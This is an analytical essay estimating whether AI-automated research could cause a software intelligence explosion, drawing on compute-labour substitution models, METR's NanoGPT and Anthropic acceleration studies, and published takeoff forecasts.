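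Developers will keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But faster research can't make new chips arrive sooner, so a software-driven takeoff would depend on what additional researchers could achieve with the chips already in place.

### A thousand times more labour

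The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers' labour and experimental compute. If σ is high, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run. Economists usually combine the two inputs in this formula:

research effort = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is experimental compute and L is human or artificial labour. Both start at 1, and each has a weight of one half. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

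Now let labour grow 1,000-fold while compute stays at 1. With σ at 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and the result is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

A thousand times more labour merely doubles research effort. With σ at 1, effort rises to the square root of 1,000, or about 32. With σ at 2, it rises to

(0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Upper limit |
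|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

If σ is below one, research effort has an upper limit, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. Progress would approach its maximum speed and then slow down as ideas became harder to find. Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Forethought's Tom Davidson. With equal weights, these estimates would limit research effort to between just under 2 and about 100 times its starting level. One estimate for American manufacturing, 0.7, gives a limit of about five times.

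Even without an upper limit, fixed compute reduces how much extra researchers contribute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the case where σ is one and compute has two-thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, and the effective value of r falls by two-thirds. Their estimates of r drop from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, leaving both well below the threshold for acceleration.

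### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the company's staff, wages, research compute and the price of renting its chips.

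The method assumes that companies try to get their research done as cheaply as possible. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute couldn't replace labour at all, companies would have kept the same amount of compute per employee. Instead, when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose 2.58%. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

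Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Their price rose faster than wages, yet labour's share of spending fell, so companies were apparently unable to save money by replacing these experiments with staff. With this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

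The second result relies on a weak measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. In their data, every company could therefore run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024 suggests that research compute was closer to nine times training compute, if everything except final runs counts as research. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over time could overturn both estimates.

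The first result has problems too. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have made little difference, but it changed the answer completely. Calculating the price of compute another way also lowered the first model's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one but, with equal weights, would still allow research to become roughly 300 times faster.

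The two models have very different implications for takeoff. If σ is above one, whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends on r, as before. If σ is below one, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could eventually cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

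### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many such models. If it also halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher, the number of researchers can double too. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ.

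This reply fails if the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the largest models. Better algorithms make each full-size run more productive, but the supply of chips still limits the number of runs. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though experiments of this size became scarcer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

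However, the largest runs kept growing over those ten years, and that growth may have supplied the easy improvements that Davidson expects to stop if the stock of chips is fixed. The record therefore shows that progress can continue with fewer experiments near that size, but not that it can continue once the largest runs stop growing.

Researchers might also learn what they need from much smaller training runs, though the past evidence is mixed. A team with few chips would have noticed the transformer's advantage, which was already about eightfold in small experiments. But it could easily have missed DeepMind's Chinchilla training recipe, which made little difference at that scale.

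Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but economists' estimates of σ measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones, so they don't cover this possibility.

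More efficient code is the most certain of these gains and probably the most limited. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their theoretical maximum during most training. Perfect code would therefore make training three to seven times faster, and would speed up experiments somewhat more because they waste more time. Any further gains would have to come from better algorithms.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of compute would have little effect until late in an explosion. The table suggests the effect could come sooner, because after a thousandfold increase in labour, research effort is already only a third as large at σ = 0.83 as at σ = 1. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

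### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of old data will settle the question. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful innovations each group produces. The budgets need to be random because a company would normally give the most compute to its most promising projects, making compute look more valuable than it is. If groups with small budgets did almost as well as groups with large ones, compute would be less of an obstacle.

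They also propose testing how well methods found in small runs work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider an explosion less likely. Checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

### Waiting for a training run

Even with enough chips, researchers have to wait for results. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 lasted 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

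Better algorithms can shorten this wait, but a shorter run produces a less capable model than a full-length one would. If improvements made training eight times as efficient, a developer whose last run took 120 days could match the old model in 15 days, train for 30 days to get twice its effective compute, or train for the full 120 days to get eight times as much. Ten 120-day runs in a row would take more than three years, even if the research between them took no time.

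The delay matters less for changes that don't need a new base model. Developers can keep post-training an existing model or improve the tools around it while the next large run is under way. They can also run many small experiments at once, as long as none depends on the result of another.

### Data from outside the laboratory

Experiments need data as well as chips, and some of that data may not exist yet. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI. Davidson expects AI to learn mostly from material it generates itself, such as programming tasks with automatic checks. He also expects automated researchers to find methods that learn from far fewer examples, since people can. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed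 vastly more practice data.

Reed replies that efficient learning can't extract information that nobody has recorded. Much of the knowledge about managing a huge computing cluster or making chips exists only in the heads of the people who do it. He thinks that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and described their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects delays like these to extend a takeoff by several years.

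Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits his work, including specialists who can attack AI systems, whom he needs for one project. He has an interest in saying this expertise is scarce because his company sells it, but the complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

A lack of data may hold back AI research less than other fields, because programs can check much of the work automatically and AI companies already employ the human experts. Cunningham and colleagues also note the 2024 finding that algorithmic progress has mostly come from getting more out of each unit of data, which would make data less of an obstacle. Data could still slow the part of a takeoff in which AI becomes far better than people at medicine, manufacturing and everything else. An AI that excels at software research might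 need years to collect the experience it needs in those fields.

### Easy improvements that run out

Automated researchers might also exhaust the improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a short robot picking apples. It works quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person can reach the whole tree. In their model,

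improvements left = s × e^(−pP − qQ) + (1 − s) × e^(−pP)

Here s is the share of improvements that agents can find, P and Q are spending on people and agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money, with q at 1 and p at 0.1 per million dollars.

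| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 19% | 10% |
| $2 million | 26% | 18% |
| $3 million | 29% | 26% |
| $5 million | 30% | 39% |
| $10 million | 30% | 63% |

Agents are ahead at first and then stop making progress. A second agent doesn't help much, because it looks for the same apples as the first. With these numbers, the cheapest plan is to spend the first $1.35 million on agents and everything after that on people.

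Each new generation of AI would therefore bring a jump in progress, followed by a return to the human pace. For the acceleration to last, each generation would have to make enough new improvements reachable to produce a larger advance in the next. On METR's measure, each doubling of the time horizon would have to lead to more than one further doubling. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that improvements to pretraining are hard to reach, because testing ideas at scale is slow and expensive. Improvements to prompts, or to the software around a model, are probably easier to reach.

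METR (2026) tested these ideas in a July study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record to calculate that a further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500.

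METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record from March 2026. It measured their *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people would achieve the same gain as the AI. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up in repeated tests. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, and their horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, they would fall to $120 and $160.

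The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He was more impressed by a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing records. Unlike the models, people needed about the same resources for each 1% cut in training time while it fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range.

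In the same study, one contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two people interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. In most of the AI agents' runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR attributes this to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and so little reason to economize. If agents do need more trials than people to find the same improvement, a shortage of compute would slow automated research more than the history of human research suggests. Each trial in the contest takes under two minutes, though, so neither people nor agents face the cost of testing ideas on the largest models.

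### Friction in the loop

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will improve itself but that the process will lose efficiency at several points. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

The first loss comes from tasks that are too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, as they did in the NanoGPT contest, but a leading model has to do many things well at once, and a change that raises one score may lower others. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

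Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. AI managers could take over this job, but he thinks they would soon have the same trouble.

Finally, people decide which projects get compute. Lambert says that agents currently make local improvements using less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that any company would let AI use billions of dollars' worth of chips without supervision. He considers this a minor source of delay by itself. It would matter most for the largest experiments, because companies have the most reason to require human approval for those.

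## What AI assistance has added to AI progress so far

In October 2026, employees at Anthropic estimated that the company's best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive. But over the previous year, Anthropic's models had improved only about twice as fast as before. Both figures come from a METR study of the company, and they differ so much because they measure different things. Claims about AI's contribution to its own development often mix up three measures:

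- *Work done by AI* is the share of tasks or code that AI produces.
- *Researcher productivity* is how much more people achieve with AI than they would without it.
- *Rate of progress* is how quickly the models' capabilities improve.

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI does all the coding instantly, each researcher can get through twice as much work. With enough chips for the extra experiments, algorithms might then improve twice as fast. But if algorithms provide only 45% of the growth in effective compute, as one estimate for language models implies, the other 55% still comes from buying and improving chips. Overall progress would be 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.45 times as fast.

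### How much of the work AI does

In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026), Anthropic also said in the post that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If both figures are right, people were still writing up to 1.6 times as much code as before (20% of eight), so most of Claude's code added to what people wrote rather than replacing it. Some of Claude's code may have been wordier than a person's, or not worth an engineer's time to write.

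In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the results. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

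OpenAI said in its September post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. But more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to the trade publication Help Net Security.

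Cunningham and colleagues report another OpenAI figure, from July 2026: the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The use of coding agents was clearly growing very fast, but their current share could be most of OpenAI's research compute or still only a small part.

AI's ability varies greatly between research tasks. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems such as making a program run faster, but the models often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models.

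In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may resist a different answer. Still, an index that counts work would have scored the agents highly on both projects despite the rejections.

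### How much more productive researchers are

The most careful evidence on productivity comes from experiments in which METR randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. In a February 2026 update on later tools (METR, 2026), AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the original study and 4% for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The real benefit could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain the most.

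Surveys produce much higher numbers.

| Evidence | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Open-source developers | 19% more time per task |
| METR trial, late 2025 | Developers from the first trial | 18% less time per task |
| METR trial, late 2025 | New recruits | 4% less time per task |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Technical workers | 1.4–2× as productive |
| Anthropic survey, Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff | 4× as productive |
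| Slack polls, Mythos 5 | Anthropic staff | About 6× as productive |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Anthropic staff | About 12× as productive |

METR's May 2026 survey asked separately about working faster and producing more value, since a person can finish many extra tasks that matter little. METR warned that people struggle to answer such complicated numerical questions. That month, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. The upward trend is more believable than any individual figure.

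Kwa tried to infer productivity from the eightfold increase in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every idea needed a fixed amount of code, even instantaneous coding would let researchers at most double both their ideas and their code. An eightfold increase means they must also be using more code for each idea, presumably because it helps. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

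Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. If researchers spent a quarter of their time coding instead of half, the same kind of formula gives only 1.7 times the output. One commenter on Kwa's note reported testing more product ideas than before without finding good ones any more often.

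### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. It measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

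METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores alone had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year equalled its progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

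METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for a majority of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". That is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. The pace rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that increase is 0.72. AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate and be responsible for about 38% of current progress.

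The result depends partly on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that one could read the public models alone as showing a single jump with Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. An unusually successful training run could produce such a jump. Continued fast gains in later models are better evidence of a lasting acceleration, though a few months is a short time to establish one.

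Anthropic's estimates had been lower. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and a later report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks from more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as requiring that overall progress be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause.

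Shortly before METR's report appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the study, thinks it already has. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but a range that starts at 1.3 doesn't establish a doubling. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) made a related criticism of the company. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

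Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to models. Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

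METR also pointed out that the 1.9 figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure measures past progress, and automating more research could speed up future progress even more.

### What the public measures show

Epoch AI's public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), shows no comparable doubling in the pace of progress over the past year. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year.

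The public index did speed up earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But the speedup began almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so AI assistance probably didn't cause it. The spread of reasoning models is a better explanation.

Anthropic could have doubled its pace without changing the public trend. The ECI trend follows the best public model from any company, so if that trend rises 14 points in a year, a company that starts 14 points behind could gain 28 points and only draw level. Unreleased models appear in the trend months later, if at all. The AECI may also use a different mix of tests from Epoch AI's index. If other developers have accelerated as much as Anthropic and release their new models, the ECI should start rising noticeably faster in 2027.

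Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, from about threefold a year to about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. METR put the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore can't be used to confirm or contradict the acceleration in Anthropic's latest models.

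### Compute was growing too

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, it is hard to say how much of the increase came from AI assistance, because AI companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Even if better AI does none of the research itself, it can speed research up by bringing in revenue that pays for more compute.

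METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute is a separate input, and a small change in its growth could have a large effect. Suppose a developer's experimental compute grew ninefold in a year instead of the usual threefold. With the two-thirds weight that one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations gives experimental compute, the extra factor of three would by itself raise research effort about 2.1-fold. METR had access to Anthropic's compute data and still gave most of the credit to AI, so there is good reason to doubt that experiments explain everything, but readers can't see how METR reached its 80% figure.

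As with the transformer and larger training runs, it may also be impossible to divide the credit neatly between the AI agents and the extra chips for their experiments. Removing either could eliminate most of the gain.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions two objections to METR's report from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One was that the redactions left too little evidence to judge. The other was that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The second objection is weaker, because spending had been growing quickly in earlier years too. Spending growth can explain an acceleration in capabilities only if that growth itself sped up, and METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up.

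METR's finding about training compute makes the speed-up in algorithms look even larger. If algorithms provided 45% of earlier progress and growth in training compute provided a steady 55%, algorithmic progress must have tripled for the total to rise 1.9-fold:

0.55 + 3 × 0.45 = 1.9

An improvement of 3.5-fold a year would have become about 43-fold a year. This is so large that Anthropic's models have probably improved more on easily checked tasks than in general, as METR suspected. The split between algorithms and compute may also have been different at Anthropic.

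### Whether the loop could sustain itself

A company can double its pace without starting an acceleration that would continue by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call progress *self-sustaining* if it would keep speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips. They express the condition using the ECI:

return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of effective compute > 1

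They set the return to research, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. On Epoch AI's data, each unit of effective compute, or about a 2.7-fold increase, raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

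Cunningham and colleagues compared this with what had happened since Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code in February 2025. At the time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview. The gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

This is about 9%, well below the threshold, and even that is probably too high, since the fourfold figure is self-reported and covers only people's work. If people's work has a weight of one-third in research and compute has the rest, a fourfold uplift in that work raises research output only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

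If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The 9% gain is also an average over 16 points, and AI may have become useful to researchers mainly towards the end. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last eight points, the recent gain would be 17% per point, just above the threshold for threefold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

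Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' model gives the same range under one plausible set of assumptions. In it, the gain from a smarter model depends on how much of the research budget goes on running AI researchers:

extra research per ECI point = γ × share of budget spent on running AI

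Here γ measures the extent to which better models can replace additional copies. Estimates based on a 2023 study put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so one ECI point has about the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies. If a developer spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%, which is a tenth to a fifth of what the loop needs.

But that share could rise quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows. Raising it from a tenth of the budget to half would make the loop five times stronger in this model. The old estimates of γ may also leave out the value of better judgement in research.

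A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster while staff and compute keep growing. If s is the loop's strength relative to the threshold, the equations imply that it eventually multiplies the rate of progress by

1 / (1 − s)

| Loop strength (s) | How much stronger it must become | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10× | 1.1× |
| 0.2 | 5× | 1.25× |
| 0.42 | 2.4× | 1.7× |
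| 0.56 | 1.8× | 2.3× |

Naam's estimate corresponds to the first two rows of the table. METR's central estimates, in which AI raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, correspond to the third row, and the 9% figure corresponds to the last. If METR's central estimates are right, Naam's loop is too weak to explain the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's lowest estimate, a 1.3-fold acceleration with 80% of it due to AI, would still fit the stronger end of his range. The formula gives the speed-up after the loop has taken full effect, so a loop that produced a 1.7-fold gain within a year might be stronger than the table indicates.

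Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. This was a fair reading of the public ECI, but METR's report six weeks later included models he couldn't have known about. His other arguments are that AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, which OpenAI's data on human intervention support, and that each further gain takes exponentially more money and compute. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of AI progress cost more than the last, though they also found that progress had sped up. Rising costs alone don't rule out acceleration, since r already allows for them.

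Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, thought the case was cogent but depended on many assumptions. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to progress as mathematics has, where he says models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the field's most famous open problems in 2026. He argues that both fields reward persistence in trying many fairly easy ideas. The comparison is useful for small improvements to code, but a model working on mathematics can check a proof without waiting for a training run.

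METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the most uncertain number directly, with a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model. A developer could give a new model to some research teams while others kept the old one, then compare how much each group's work improved the next model. If the new model scored two points higher on the ECI, the teams using it would have to produce about a third more than the others for the loop to reach the threshold.

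## Published estimates of how long the gap would last

Published estimates of takeoff range from days to decades, partly because they cover different intervals. In Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff starts when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work and ends when it can do all of it. In the 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027*, it starts with AI that matches the best human programmers and ends with AI far better than people at every kind of thinking.

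Cotra's estimate, the newest in the table below, is the only one that starts from the present. She wrote in November 2026 that if the recent acceleration at Anthropic kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark joined a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* It warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less.

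| Estimate | Start | End | Length | Can compute grow? | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI+ | AI++ | Decades, possibly years | Not specified | Machines designing better machines |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Days or weeks plausible | Yes | Research effort relative to difficulty |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | About 3 years | Yes | Growth in effective compute |
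| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman programmer | Superintelligence | About 13 months | Not needed | Speed of automated research |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Fully automated AI research | None | 60% chance of at least 3 years' progress in one year | No | Starting speed-up and r |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Progress ten times as fast | About 1.5 years | Not needed | r |
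| Cotra, 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year | Yes | Compounding acceleration |

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 model bases the length of takeoff on how much more effective compute is needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. His central guess was 10,000 times as much. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that pace takeoff would last four years. The median is shorter, about three years, because in the model companies spend more on chips as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over part of the research on chips and software.

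Nobody has measured the gap between human-level and far-superhuman AI. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, crossing it would take two years if it were a factor of 100 and six if it were a factor of a million. Davidson thought that going from AI that can do everything people can to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, since AI would by then be doing all the research.

GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, has a similar structure. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. But the model ends when AI can do all the work, so it gives no estimate of how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take.

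### Years of human research, done faster

In their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. A step that would take human researchers ten years would take about five months if AI made research 25 times as fast.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives a median of eight months from a superhuman programmer to a "superintelligent AI researcher", and another five months to superintelligence in every field. It estimates how long each step would take human researchers without AI help, then shortens that time to account for AI speeding up the research. The estimates of human research time are the weakest part of this method, because nobody has ever built a superintelligent researcher and there is no record of how long it takes people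 to do so.

In December 2025, the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model*, which covers both the arrival of advanced AI and the takeoff. In this model, AI first automates coding, then develops "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Progress then accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The new model puts fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before then.

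The model is also hard to test. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, compared with only eight in METR's own alternative. Changing only the parameter that sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This uncertainty is about when takeoff begins, but a model so sensitive to one trend is a poor basis for forecasting precisely what follows.

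### A model of software alone

Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute fixed and calculate how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to software research, with a median of 1.2, and p determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress: doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^p. With p set at 0.3, that makes progress only 23% faster. A "doubling" of software is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies.

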